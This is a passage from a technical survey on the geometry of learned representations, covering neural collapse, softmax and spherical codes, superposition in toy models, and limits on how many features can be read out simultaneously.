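| Octahedron | 1 | 0 | 0.958 |
| Icosahedron diagonals | 0.447 | 0.447 | 1.004 |

The icosahedron diagonals form an ETF but have a higher loss than the octahedron. At lower temperatures all the losses shrink, but the ratio between them grows. At τ = 0.1 the loss is 0.00009 for the square and 0.026 for the four lines, nearly 300 times as high. So the configuration that minimizes cross-entropy is in general not an ETF and does not attain the Welch bound.

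Frame theory does matter at high temperatures. Lu and Steinerberger expand the loss for large τ. Leaving out constants and a term that vanishes when the vectors sum to zero, the total over all classes is approximately

‖U‖²/(nτ) + (frame potential)/(2nτ²),

where U is the sum of the vectors. The first term dominates, so the vectors should sum to zero, and among such sets the frame potential should be small. Both arrangements of four vectors are tight frames with a frame potential of 8, but only the square's vectors sum to zero. Even in this limit, the loss depends on the total squared overlap and not on the coherence.

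### The one-versus-rest margin

When the temperature τ is low, the loss depends almost entirely on the training example whose correct class score has the smallest lead over its highest wrong class score. Jiang and colleagues prove that as τ goes to zero, the minimisers converge to arrangements that maximise this smallest lead.

Fix the weight vectors, and let C be the convex hull of all of them except w_k, which is the set of their weighted averages. Let v be the point of C nearest to w_k. The unit activation with the best lead for class k points from v towards w_k, and its lead is the distance from w_k to v. No other unit activation h does better, because v is a weighted average of the other weight vectors, so the lead over at least one of them is at most ⟨w_k − v, h⟩, which is at most the distance from w_k to v.

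This distance is the one-versus-rest margin of class k. A softmax code is a set of n unit vectors whose smallest one-versus-rest margin is as large as possible.

In the plane, a vector whose neighbours are at angles a and b on either side has margin 2 sin(a/2) sin(b/2). The margin is 1 for the square, and the smallest margin is 0.541 for the four lines 45 degrees apart. The regular polygon is always best in the plane, because the smallest margin is at most the geometric mean of all the margins, and this mean is largest when the angles are equal. Each angle appears in two margins, so the geometric mean of sin(a/2) sin(b/2) is the square of the geometric mean of the half-angle sines, which equal angles maximize because log sin is concave.

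When n classes form a regular polygon, the margin is 2 sin²(π/n), which is about 0.002 for 100 classes. With a margin m, the loss per class is at most log(1 + (n−1)e^(−m/τ)). This bound is small only if τ is well below m/log n, which is about 0.0004 for the 100-class polygon. Bounds by Jiang and colleagues imply that more dimensions help greatly, since the dimension needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of n.

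The theory was tested on a ResNet18 with a ten-dimensional last layer, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR100. At low temperatures, the activations collapsed, the weights matched the class means and the smallest margin approached its optimum. Low temperatures were also necessary for high test accuracy. The weights and activations in these networks were normalised to length 1. When ordinary weight decay was used instead, with many classes, the lengths and spacing were unequal.

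### When are softmax codes the best-separated points?

A spherical code is a set of n points on a sphere whose largest signed overlap between any two points is as small as possible. Finding one is called the Tammes problem. A spherical code maximises the smallest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour, while a softmax code maximises the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of all the others.

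Jiang and colleagues proved that the two coincide for n ≤ d+1, where both are simplexes, and for d = 2, where both are regular polygons. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) extends this to n from d+2 to 2d. In that range, the largest cosine between vectors in a spherical code is 0, by Rankin's orthoplex bound. For each w_k, the other vectors then lie on or beyond the plane through the origin perpendicular to w_k, so every margin is at least 1.

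The proof of the converse uses Radon's theorem, which splits any d+2 or more vectors into two groups whose convex hulls meet. If the hulls meet but not at the origin, some margin is below 1. If they meet at the origin, the convex hull of the others contains the origin whichever vector we leave out, so no margin exceeds 1. In that case, if another vector makes an acute angle θ with w_k, the margin of w_k is at most sin θ, because the hull contains the segment from the origin to that vector.

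The readout is also tied in this range, meaning that the best activation for class k points along w_k. This follows because every margin is 1 and the hull contains the origin, so the origin is the point in the hull nearest to w_k.

The best arrangement in this range often depends on the temperature. With six classes in four dimensions, two triangles in orthogonal planes have margin 1, and so does a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite vectors orthogonal to it. At τ = 1 the triangles have the lower loss, 0.9361 per class against 0.9373. At τ = 0.1 the tetrahedron and opposite pair have the lower loss, 0.000124 against 0.000137. Pairs of orthogonal vectors cause most of the loss at low temperatures, and the triangles have nine such pairs to the other arrangement's eight. At high temperatures the frame potential matters, and only the triangles form a tight frame. Alcala and colleagues prove more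 generally that, among softmax codes with a tied readout, the best arrangement is one simplex as large as possible plus opposite pairs at low temperatures, and simplexes of nearly equal size at high temperatures.

For more than 2d points in d dimensions, the best-separated arrangement is known only in special cases. *The Tammes Problem* lists the icosahedron as a solution for 12 points in three dimensions and the 600-cell (2024) as a solution for 120 points in four. Whether softmax codes are always spherical codes remains open.

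### Uniformity and Grassmannian frames

*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that class means spread as uniformly as possible over the sphere. It measures uniformity with an energy in which every pair of points repels, whereas a spherical code depends only on the closest pairs.

The most uniform arrangement can depend on the choice of energy, much as the best softmax code depends on the temperature. *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021) collects results showing that the simplex and the orthoplex each minimise a very broad class of energies at once, but no set of d+2 to 2d−1 points does.

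Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, proposed Grassmannian frames as the replacement for the simplex, defining them as sets of unit vectors with the lowest possible coherence. But in their theorem, gradient descent minimises the largest signed inner product, so the solutions are spherical codes. For four classes in the plane, the Grassmannian frame consists of unit vectors along four lines 45 degrees apart, whereas the theorem gives the corners of a square.

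Lu and Steinerberger prove a weaker form of uniformity. With the dimension and temperature fixed, the fraction of the optimal vectors in any region of the sphere approaches the region's share of the surface as n goes to infinity. Independent random directions also have this property, so the theorem doesn't determine how far apart neighbouring vectors are.

### Which class goes where

Which class gets which corner matters in a square, where some corners are closer together than others, but not in a simplex, where all pairs are equally far apart. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with a two-dimensional last layer to recognise cars, lorries, cats and dogs. In all five runs, cats and dogs ended up at neighbouring corners. When they fixed the classifier in advance with cats and dogs at opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments.

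When there are too few dimensions for a simplex, the geometry can thus reflect similarity between classes, but a fixed classifier is also riskier. Instead of fixing the classifier, Jiang and colleagues set each weight vector to a running average of its class mean, and got about the same accuracy as with ordinary training.

### Softmax codes without a shortage of dimensions

Deep networks can also favour a softmax code when a simplex would fit. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied the unconstrained features model with several linear layers and no penalty on the weights.

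With four classes, a square can have a larger margin than a simplex if the scores are a product of enough matrices. Suppose there are p matrices, including the matrix of activations, and the squared entries of each add up to 1. For a simplex, each matrix has three nonzero singular values of 1/√3, and the margin is 3^(−p/2). For a square, each has two of 1/√2, and the margin is 2^(−p/2)/2. With two matrices, the simplex has the larger margin, 1/3 compared with 1/4. With four, the square has the larger margin, 1/8 compared with 1/9, because each nonzero singular value can be larger when there are fewer of them.

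Garrod and colleagues prove that the regular polygon is optimal in the limit of infinite depth, under some symmetry assumptions. But large random starting matrices initially push the scores towards a simplex, which may explain why wide networks usually collapse to a simplex. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding layers to the classifier lowered the rank of the average scores, while widening the classifier generally raised the rank. Test accuracy tended to be worse when the rank was lower.

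### *Linguistic Collapse*

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for neural collapse in 230 language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters and activations of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. They trained the models for up to ten epochs on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories containing 29,233 different tokens. Each token was a class, and its class mean was the average activation over the contexts that preceded it.

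Larger and longer-trained models had less variability within classes and more evenly spread class means, and their predictions agreed more often with the nearest-class-mean rule. But the cosines between class means became more unequal with scale, and the match between weights and class means did not consistently improve.

All of these measures could improve together just because the models get bigger. To control for this, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one model on the same data in different orders and correlated each measure with validation loss.

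| Measure | R² with validation loss | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the nearest class mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| Uniform spread of class means | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Match between weights and class means | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Equal angles | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Low variability within classes | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths | 0.03 | 0.49 |

The first three would remain significant after a correction for testing several measures at once, but the others wouldn't. The models were also small, and each was trained for only one pass over the data. The correlations suggest that uniform spread is a better measure than equal angles when n exceeds d+1, but they don't show that it improves predictions.

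Average cosines are not evidence of a simplex. Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that n centred vectors of equal length always have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(n−1), because they sum to zero. The cosines in a square average −1/3, just as they do in a tetrahedron, and only their spread distinguishes the two shapes. Abrahao retracts some of his earlier claims for this reason.

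### Contexts with several continuations

An image in a standard dataset has one correct label, but a context can have several possible next tokens. In TinyStories, a comma follows "Once upon a time" in about three-quarters of cases. To match this frequency, the model must give the comma about three times the total probability of the alternatives, however long it trains.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) divides the scores into two parts. One stays finite and reproduces the frequencies of the possible next tokens, while the other keeps growing and separates those tokens from the ones that never follow the context. The growing part depends only on which tokens can follow, so contexts with the same possible next tokens collapse together within a subspace, even if the probabilities of those tokens differ. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives the directions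 of the word and context vectors from the singular vectors of a matrix recording which tokens follow which contexts. The geometry therefore reflects shared continuations and need not be equiangular.

Two tokens that are as likely as each other in every context should have the same weight vector, so their best absolute overlap is 1. With the activations fixed, cross-entropy is convex in the weights, so replacing both vectors with their average doesn't increase the loss, and it lowers any penalty on squared length unless the vectors were already equal. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) tested whether the vectors of synonyms merge in a synthetic language, and found that recovering the groups of synonyms depended strongly on how well the model fitted the true probabilities.

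Contexts that precede the same token, on the other hand, often need different activations. Suppose a model must choose between "he" and "she". The difference between their scores, ⟨w_he − w_she, h⟩, has to change with the context, so h can't be constant. Abrahao proves that the variance of h over such contexts is at least

16 q(1−q) I / R²,

where q is the average probability of one token, I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is the length of the difference between the weight vectors. If the tokens are equally common and the context settles the choice completely, I = log 2 and the variance must be at least 2.8/R².

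In 13 of the 14 pretrained models that Abrahao measured, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79–91% of the variance in the activations just before the last layer. In the other, GPT-2 XL, they accounted for 69%. Predicting well requires some of this variability, so it is not just unfinished collapse.

### Unequal token frequencies

Some tokens are thousands of times more common than others. In 2022, Thrampoulidis and others described SELI, a generalisation of the simplex for classes of unequal size. When the dimension is large enough and the penalty on the weights goes to zero, every training example still receives the scores that a simplex would give it, but the lengths and angles of the vectors depend on the class sizes.

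Abrahao extends this to categories of tokens, such as nouns or punctuation marks. If a category has m tokens, the sum of their squared weights includes m times the squared length of their average weight vector. Weight decay therefore penalises that average in proportion to the number of different tokens in the category, not to how often they occur. In a simplified model with two categories, the length of each category's average is inversely proportional to its number of tokens. The output weights of real models showed the predicted ordering in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary coverage and grouping.

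### Contexts that occur only once

Long contexts almost never repeat, so most have only one observed continuation even if several are possible. If the labels are equally common and the dimension is large enough for a simplex, the theory then predicts one that ignores similarities in meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this on small transformers in *Structure Before Collapse*. In one artificial language, two colours and four shapes combined to give eight labels. Early in training, contexts that shared a colour or shape had similar activations, although nothing in the labels marked them as related. After thousands of epochs, the similarities faded and the activations moved towards a simplex.

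In a second language, with 100 labels of unequal frequency, the similarities also appeared early and later weakened, but the final activations still had irregular overlaps. Real language models are usually trained on most of their data only once, so they may never reach the late phase.

Training took a different course in real models. In saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, Abrahao found that the share of variance due to differences between broad token categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes.

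## Why do toy models form small simplexes instead of one large equiangular frame?

A simplex in a 30-dimensional space can have at most 31 vectors, so the toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained to store 400 features in 30 dimensions could not put them all into one simplex. At many levels of sparsity, the model divided the space into small orthogonal subspaces and put a few features in each, often as a small simplex, instead of spreading all the features evenly over the whole space.

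### The observed shapes

All 400 features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and only the level of sparsity changed from one model to the next. To identify the shapes, Elhage and colleagues computed a dimensionality for each feature,

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / (sum over all j of ⟨ŵ_i, w_j⟩²),

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to unit length and the sum includes j = i. D_i is 1 for a feature that is orthogonal to all the others. It is 0 for a feature that the model has dropped. If m unit vectors form a tight frame in r dimensions, each of them has dimensionality r/m. The measured values clustered at a few fractions:

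| Dimensionality | Shape | Vectors | Dimensions | Simplex? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 1/2 | antipodal (opposite) pair | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 | no |
| 3/8 | square antiprism | 8 | 3 | no |

The average number of stored features per dimension stayed at two over a wide range of sparsity, because the models kept using antipodal pairs.

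Some shapes that look new are combinations of smaller ones. Five points on a sphere repel each other into a triangular bipyramid, which has a triangle around the equator and a point at each pole. The toy models had features with dimensionality 2/3 and 1/2, the values for a triangle and a pair in orthogonal subspaces, rather than the 3/5 that each would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally.

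Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced similar dimensionality plots. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) retrained a toy model and found antipodal pairs with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. It then tried to recover the features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find feature directions in another network's activations. The autoencoders often learned a single direction for both members of a pair. That direction responded to only one of the two features, so removing it had no effect on the other, even though the direction matched almost perfectly.

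### One active feature

When inputs are very sparse, most inputs that aren't empty have just one active feature. Suppose feature i is active in the amount t, all feature directions have length 1 and there is no bias. The model reads feature i correctly. For every other feature j it outputs ReLU(t⟨w_i, w_j⟩), which should be zero. The squared error is therefore

t² × (sum over j ≠ i of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩², counting only positive overlaps).

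When only one feature is active, negative overlaps cause no error, however large they are, because ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A simplex has only negative overlaps, so the model recovers that feature exactly.

The error is zero for every feature only if no two feature directions have a positive overlap, and this already explains most of the geometry. When n ≥ d+2, the sets of directions that meet this condition are those that attain Rankin's orthoplex bound. They contain mutually orthogonal groups, each with one more vector than the number of dimensions it spans. They reach the maximum of 2d vectors only if every group is an antipodal pair.

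With more than 2d features, some positive overlap is unavoidable, and a model can only keep it small. This may be why Elhage and colleagues found square antiprisms rather than cubes. Turning the top face of a cube by 45 degrees gives a square antiprism. Both shapes are tight frames of eight vectors in three dimensions, so their total squared overlap is the same, but more of the antiprism's is from negative overlaps, which ReLU removes. The squares of the positive overlaps add up to 0.260 for each corner of the antiprism, compared with 0.333 for each corner of the cube.

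### Six features in three dimensions

Six features in three dimensions are the smallest case that allows both an arrangement of several simplexes and an ETF that isn't a simplex. The simplexes are three antipodal pairs along orthogonal axes, which together form an octahedron. The ETF has one vector along each of the six diagonals of an icosahedron.

The octahedron and the ETF have the same total squared overlap. In the octahedron, each of the 6 vectors has an overlap of −1 with its opposite and 0 with the others, so the squared overlaps sum to 6. In the ETF, each of the 30 ordered pairs of vectors has a squared overlap of 1/5, which also gives 6. This is the minimum, n(n−d)/d, so both sets are tight frames.

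With one active feature and no bias, the octahedron gives no error. The error of the ETF depends on which way each vector points along its diagonal. If one vector points straight down and the other five point upwards in a ring around the vertical axis, the downward vector has an overlap of −0.447 with each of the others. Each vector in the ring has an overlap of +0.447 with its two neighbours in the ring and −0.447 with the other three vectors.

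No choice of signs gives fewer than these five positive pairs. If P pairs are positive and N are negative, the squared length of the sum of all six vectors is 6 + 2(P − N)/√5. This can't be negative, so P − N is at least −6.7. Since P + N = 15, P is at least 5.

When a ring feature has value t, its two neighbours each produce a false reading of 0.447t, so the total squared error is 0.4t². The downward feature causes no error. Averaged over the six features, the error is t²/3. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, the average of t² is 1/3 and the expected error is 1/9 ≈ 0.111. Always outputting zero would give an expected error of 1/3. If all six vectors pointed upwards, ten pairs would have positive inner products instead of five, and the expected error would double to 0.222.

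Larger ETFs have the same problem. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that in a real ETF with more than d+1 vectors, every vector, with at most one exception, has roughly as many positive overlaps as negative ones. In the example above, the downward vector is the exception. So ReLU can remove only part of the interference in an ETF, unless the ETF is a simplex.

### What a bias changes

A negative bias can remove positive interference too. If every feature is either 0 or 1, a bias of −0.447 cancels the false readings in the icosahedron example but reduces the correct reading from 1 to 0.553. Multiplying the Gram matrix and the bias by 1.81 restores the correct reading to 1, so the ETF also recovers any single feature exactly.

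This doesn't work when the amounts vary, because the bias subtracts the same number from a faint feature as from a strong one. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derive an exact formula for the loss with one active feature, including biases and lengths. Applying it to the icosahedron diagonals, with one length and one bias for all five ring vectors, gives an optimal squared length of about 1.62 and an optimal bias of about −0.51. The model then outputs zero for a ring feature whenever its amount is below 0.31, and still produces small false readings when the amount is high.

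| | Octahedron | Icosahedron diagonals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total squared overlap | 6 | 6 |
| Coherence | 1 | 0.447 |
| Largest signed overlap | 0 | 0.447 |
| Error with one active feature, no bias | 0 | 0.111 |
| Error with the best bias and lengths | 0 | 0.031 |

The bias removes almost three quarters of the ETF's error, but the octahedron has no error. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with six features in three dimensions, split into two sets of three, with the features in each set always active together. The octahedron was a strong attractor, and the features in each antipodal pair came from different sets.

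### Errors from features that fire together

An antipodal pair fails when both of its features are active. If each is independently active with probability p, this happens with probability p². For features that are either 0 or 1, Shi and colleagues calculate that the pair's expected error is 2p², compared with p for a model that stores one feature exactly and always outputs zero for the other, so the pair is better if p is below 1/2. They also show that the best linear readout of an antipodal pair explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

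Larger simplexes have smaller overlaps, so their features interfere less when two of them are active, but they store fewer features per dimension. The table gives the error per feature for small p, without biases:

| Simplex | Features per dimension | Features in 30 dimensions | Error, amounts 0 or 1 | Error, uniform amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair | 2 | 60 | p² | 0.167p² |
| Triangle | 3/2 | 45 | p²/2 | 0.125p² |
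| Tetrahedron | 4/3 | 40 | p²/3 | 0.093p² |
| One simplex of 31 | 31/30 | 31 | p²/30 | 0.011p² |

When feature values are uniformly distributed, dropping a feature adds about p/3 to the loss. At p = 0.05 this is 0.017, while storing the feature in a pair adds 0.0004. If many features remain unstored, a model therefore lowers its loss far more by storing additional features than by reducing interference among those already stored. This favours pairs over triangles, and triangles over one large simplex.

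If the number of features is fixed and small enough to fit, the comparison is closer. When feature amounts are 0 or 1 and no overlaps are positive, two active features with overlap s each have a squared error of s². The expected error is approximately p² times the total squared overlap, which is smallest for a tight frame. For a group of r+1 unit vectors in r dimensions, the only tight frame without positive overlaps is the regular simplex. The errors from inputs with two active features therefore explain why each group is regular, while the errors from inputs with one active feature explain why the groups are separate.

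Uniform amounts weaken this second effect. When a strong feature suppresses a faint one, the error can't exceed the faint one's amount, so a single large overlap adds less error than its square would imply. Elhage and colleagues call the equilateral triangle the optimal way to store three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. This is correct for small p when amounts are 0 or 1, since the triangle's error is 1.5p² and the error of a pair plus a feature with its own dimension is 2p². With uniform amounts, however, the triangle's error is 3p²/8 and the alternative's is p²/3. The triangle is still a shallow local minimum, which may be one reason training sometimes ends there.

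Correlations between features affect which of them share a subspace. In the toy model, features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions, where they seldom cancel, and features that often occur together tend to be orthogonal. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studied correlated features in autoencoders with a ReLU in the decoder. Narrow autoencoders arranged the features in a circle, and wider ones arranged them in antipodal pairs.

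### More than two features per dimension

In d dimensions, antipodal pairs can store only 2d features. If the features are sparse enough, a model does better by allowing some positive overlap between them and removing it with a bias.

Suppose the largest positive overlap is s, and a bias removes all interference from a single active feature. The model then outputs zero for amounts below s. For uniform amounts and the best choice of length, the average error works out as

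s²(3 + s)/12,

compared with 1/3 for a dropped feature. For the pentagon, s is 0.309 and the error is 0.026. Storing four of the five features in two pairs and dropping the fifth gives an average error of 1/15 ≈ 0.067. With one active feature at a time, the pentagon is better.

Elhage and colleagues found regular pentagons when they trained models on five features in two dimensions with p = 0.05. The models had slightly negative biases, and longer vectors to compensate. When one feature became much rarer than the others, the model dropped it and arranged the other four in two antipodal pairs.

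For six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues calculate a loss of 0.048 for the hexagon and 0.069 for a pentagon with one feature dropped. By the same formula, the loss is 0.111 for a square with two features dropped. During training, the loss fell in sudden steps as the model moved from one polygon to another. The final shape can therefore depend on how long training lasts as well as on which shape has the lowest loss.

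A bias also makes larger ETFs more competitive. The ETF made of four tetrahedra has 16 vectors in six dimensions with overlaps of ±1/3. With a bias that removes all the interference, its error is 0.031. Antipodal pairs can store only 12 of the 16 features, and dropping the other four gives an average error of 0.083.

But a set with unequal overlaps does better still. One such set comes from the ETF of 28 vectors in seven dimensions, with signs chosen so that one vector has overlap +1/3 with the other 27. Projecting those 27 onto the six dimensions orthogonal to it and rescaling them to unit length changes an overlap of 1/3 to (1/3 − 1/9)/(8/9) = 1/4 and an overlap of −1/3 to −1/2. The resulting set holds 11 more features than the 16-vector ETF in six dimensions, and its error is only 0.017. Its coherence is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for that ETF, but all the overlaps of size 1/2 are negative,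 and the largest positive overlap is 1/4.

These comparisons assume one active feature at a time. When several are active, small positive and negative overlaps add up, and whether a bias can still separate active features from inactive ones depends on how many are active.

### A loss that ignores the sign

Small simplexes form because the loss treats positive and negative overlaps differently. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a model whose loss doesn't. The task is to compute the single number v_1 x_1² + … + v_n x_n², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The model has only d neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the total plus a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss with the best bias is

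(K − 1) × (sum over i of (‖w_i‖² − v_i)²) + 2 × (sum over i ≠ j of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²),

where K is the average of x_i⁴, the kurtosis.

The overlaps appear in the loss only as squares, so opposite vectors have no advantage. For six equally important features in three dimensions, every tight frame of six equally long vectors has the same loss, including the octahedron and the icosahedron diagonals. The loss doesn't require equal overlaps, so it doesn't favour an ETF either. A loss that summed the fourth powers of the overlaps would favour one, because for a given sum of squares, the sum of fourth powers is smallest when all the squares are equal.

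In this model, Scherlis and colleagues always found one large block of overlapping features, aside from features that had their own dimension and features that the model dropped. When all features are equally important, this is expected by chance, because most tight frames don't split into orthogonal parts and the loss doesn't favor those that do.

Splitting features into separate blocks can increase the loss when their importances differ. Scherlis and colleagues, who call the dimensionality D_i "capacity", show that more important features should get more of it. In a block that uses its space fully, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions it occupies. For example, three features with ideal capacities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 fit together in two dimensions. No smaller group of them adds up to a whole number, so they can't be divided into separate blocks without changing their capacities.

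Sparsity still determines whether features share dimensions at all. If the kurtosis K is at most 3, the value for a normal distribution, the best solution gives each of the d most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. If K is above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. For a feature that is active with probability p and then uniform on an interval around zero, K is 9/(5p), so sharing can begin when p falls below 0.6.

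### Thousands of features

One large frame also replaces the small shapes in large toy models. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained models with up to 8,192 features and a ReLU output. The encoder and decoder had separate weights, so the product of their weight matrices plays the role of the Gram matrix.

As the number of features grew, this matrix became more uniform. In one model with 512 features and p = 4.5%, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29 and the biases close to −0.18. The off-diagonal entries were small, with a mean of about zero, and looked like noise. On average, 23 features were active at once, so the interference with any one feature was a sum of many small terms and approximately followed a bell curve. The effect of such interference depends only on its mean and variance, and the bias can correct for the mean.

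If the diagonal entries are scaled to 1, the variance of the interference is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(n/d − 1).

The first factor is the variance of a single feature. The second is the smallest possible total squared overlap per feature, as in the bound on the frame potential. The minimum is reached only when the matrix is a multiple of a projection, which makes it the Gram matrix of a tight frame. The argument does not require the overlaps to be equal in size.

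To test this, Cowsik and colleagues built a projection from randomly chosen rows of a Hadamard matrix. Its pattern resembles a Persian rug and looks nothing like the trained weights. After they adjusted its scale and bias, its loss essentially matched that of the trained models. For very sparse features, the loss per feature is roughly p²n/d, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as p is much smaller than d/n. Dropping a feature adds a loss of p/3, so a large frame can store many more than 2d features with little loss.

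At exactly two features per dimension, though, antipodal pairs should still be better. Their error is p²/6 per feature. In the large frame with n = 2d, the variance of the interference is about p/3 for small p. A feature is active with probability p, so the noise in active features alone contributes about p²/3, twice the pairs' entire error. Cowsik and colleagues show that their trained models are as good as the best *symmetric* solution, in which interference is spread evenly over many features. Antipodal pairs are not symmetric in this sense. If large models with n = 2d also spread their interference, as the measurements suggest, training doesn't reach the best arrangement.

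The geometry can differ again when some features are more frequent than others. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a toy model by Liu, Liu and Gore in which the directions of the more frequent features resemble an ETF.

### Full capacity and tight frames

Both the small simplexes and the large frames use almost all available capacity. *Spectral Superposition* reports 3,200 training runs of the toy model with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and activation probabilities from 0.01 to 1. The dimensionalities D_i added up to about d in every run.

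The sum can't exceed d, and the proof shows what happens when it gets there. Let F = WW^T, and assume that the feature directions span the space, so that F has an inverse. Then D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / (w_i^T F w_i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_i^T F w_i)(w_i^T F⁻¹ w_i),

so D_i is at most w_i^T F⁻¹ w_i. Adding this up over all features gives the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d. The sum reaches d only if the inequality is an equality for every feature, and that requires each w_i to be an eigenvector of F. Features with different eigenvalues are then orthogonal, and those with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame in the subspace they span. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved an equivalent result in 2022.

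The theorem applies to all the shapes in this section but doesn't determine which one forms. Thirty mutually orthogonal antipodal pairs of unit vectors in 30 dimensions give F = 2I, and so does any other tight frame of 60 unit vectors in that space. Since all the features have the same eigenvalue, the pairs form a single group under the theorem. Tightness determines the shape, up to signs, only when the frame has one more vector than its space has dimensions, and the shape is then a simplex.

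When n is much larger than d, random directions also come close to full capacity. The dimensionalities of 1,024 random directions add up to about 15.8 in 16 dimensions, but only about 342 in 512 dimensions. A sum close to d therefore doesn't show that training has organised the features, except in the wider models.

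## How many features can be active at once before they are misread?

Features can be misread even when their directions are nearly orthogonal, because an activation is a sum of directions and their overlaps add up. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have overlaps of at most about 0.11, so a single active feature is easy to identify. But if ten features are active and each has an overlap of 0.1 with an eleventh, the eleventh gets a reading of 1, as if it were active too. The number of directions that fit below some overlap therefore doesn't determine how many can be active at once.

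### The coherence argument

Take n unit vectors with coherence μ, a tied readout and features that are either 0 or 1. When k features are active, the reading of an inactive feature is a sum of k overlaps, so it is at most kμ. The reading of an active feature is 1 plus k−1 overlaps, so it is at least 1 − (k−1)μ. One threshold separates all active features from all inactive ones if

kμ < 1 − (k−1)μ, or equivalently k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

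When n is much larger than d, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least about 1/√d. The argument can then guarantee at most about √d/2 active features, for any choice of directions. The Kerdock set of 8.4 million vectors in 4,096 dimensions has coherence 1/64, so any 32 of its features can be active together without being misread. As Shi and colleagues point out, the √d/2 limit applies to what coherence can prove, and other arguments may guarantee more.

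### An exact test for the worst case

Ivanitskiy and colleagues replaced the coherence argument with an exact test of whether the readout ReLU(W^T Wx + b) recovers the support, meaning exactly which features are active. Each feature is 0 or 1 and has its own bias. The worst-case limit is the largest k for which a single choice of biases recovers the support of every input with at most k active features.

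For a feature i, let P be the sum of its k largest positive overlaps with other features. Let N be the sum of the absolute values of its k−1 most negative overlaps.

1. If feature i is inactive, the active features can raise its reading to P. The output must still be zero, so b_i can be at most −P.
2. If feature i is active, the other k−1 active features can lower its reading to 1 − N. The output must still be positive, so b_i must be greater than N − 1.

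A suitable bias exists exactly when P + N < 1, and the set passes if this holds for every feature. Sorting each row of the Gram matrix is enough to check this. The corresponding condition in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, is hard to verify for a given matrix.

For a simplex, every overlap is −1/d, so P = 0 and N = (k−1)/d. The condition holds up to k = d, so any d of the d+1 features can be active at once without being misread. If all d+1 are active, their directions sum to zero and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

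The simplex stores only one more feature than an orthogonal basis, which stores d features with no limit on how many can be active. The simplex also weakens the signal when many features are active. In 100 dimensions, when 100 of the 101 features are active, each active feature has a reading of only 0.01.

A second extra feature lowers the limit much further. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that if n is at least d+2, linear readouts with thresholds cannot identify every feature once more than d/2 features (rounded up) may be active. Any d+2 vectors in d dimensions have a nontrivial linear combination that equals zero and whose coefficients also sum to zero. Rearranging it gives a weighted average of inputs that contain some feature i and a weighted average of inputs that don't, with identical activations, so no linear threshold can separate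 the two groups. For even d, two simplexes in orthogonal halves of the space attain the limit, with d+2 features and up to d/2 active at once.

More generally, when the vectors form orthogonal groups, each a simplex of r+1 vectors in r dimensions, the worst-case limit is k = r. If all r+1 vectors in a group are active, they cancel.

In a real ETF with more than d+1 vectors, all overlaps are μ or −μ. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the near balance of signs in its Gram matrix to show that at least one feature has enough overlaps of each sign to make P = kμ and N = (k−1)μ. The condition becomes (2k−1)μ < 1, so the coherence argument is exact here. The limit is half of the rounded-up inverse coherence, rounded down:

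k = ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋.

| Set | Features n | Dimensions d | Coherence | Worst-case limit k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One simplex | d+1 | d | 1/d | d |
| Orthogonal tetrahedra | 4d/3 | d | 1/3 | 3 |
| Orthogonal triangles | 3d/2 | d | 1/2 | 2 |
| Antipodal pairs | 2d | d | 1 | 1 |
| ETF | 6 | 3 | 1/√5 | 1 |
| ETF | 28 | 7 | 1/3 | 1 |
| ETF | 276 | 23 | 1/5 | 2 |
| ETF | 50 | 25 | 1/7 | 3 |

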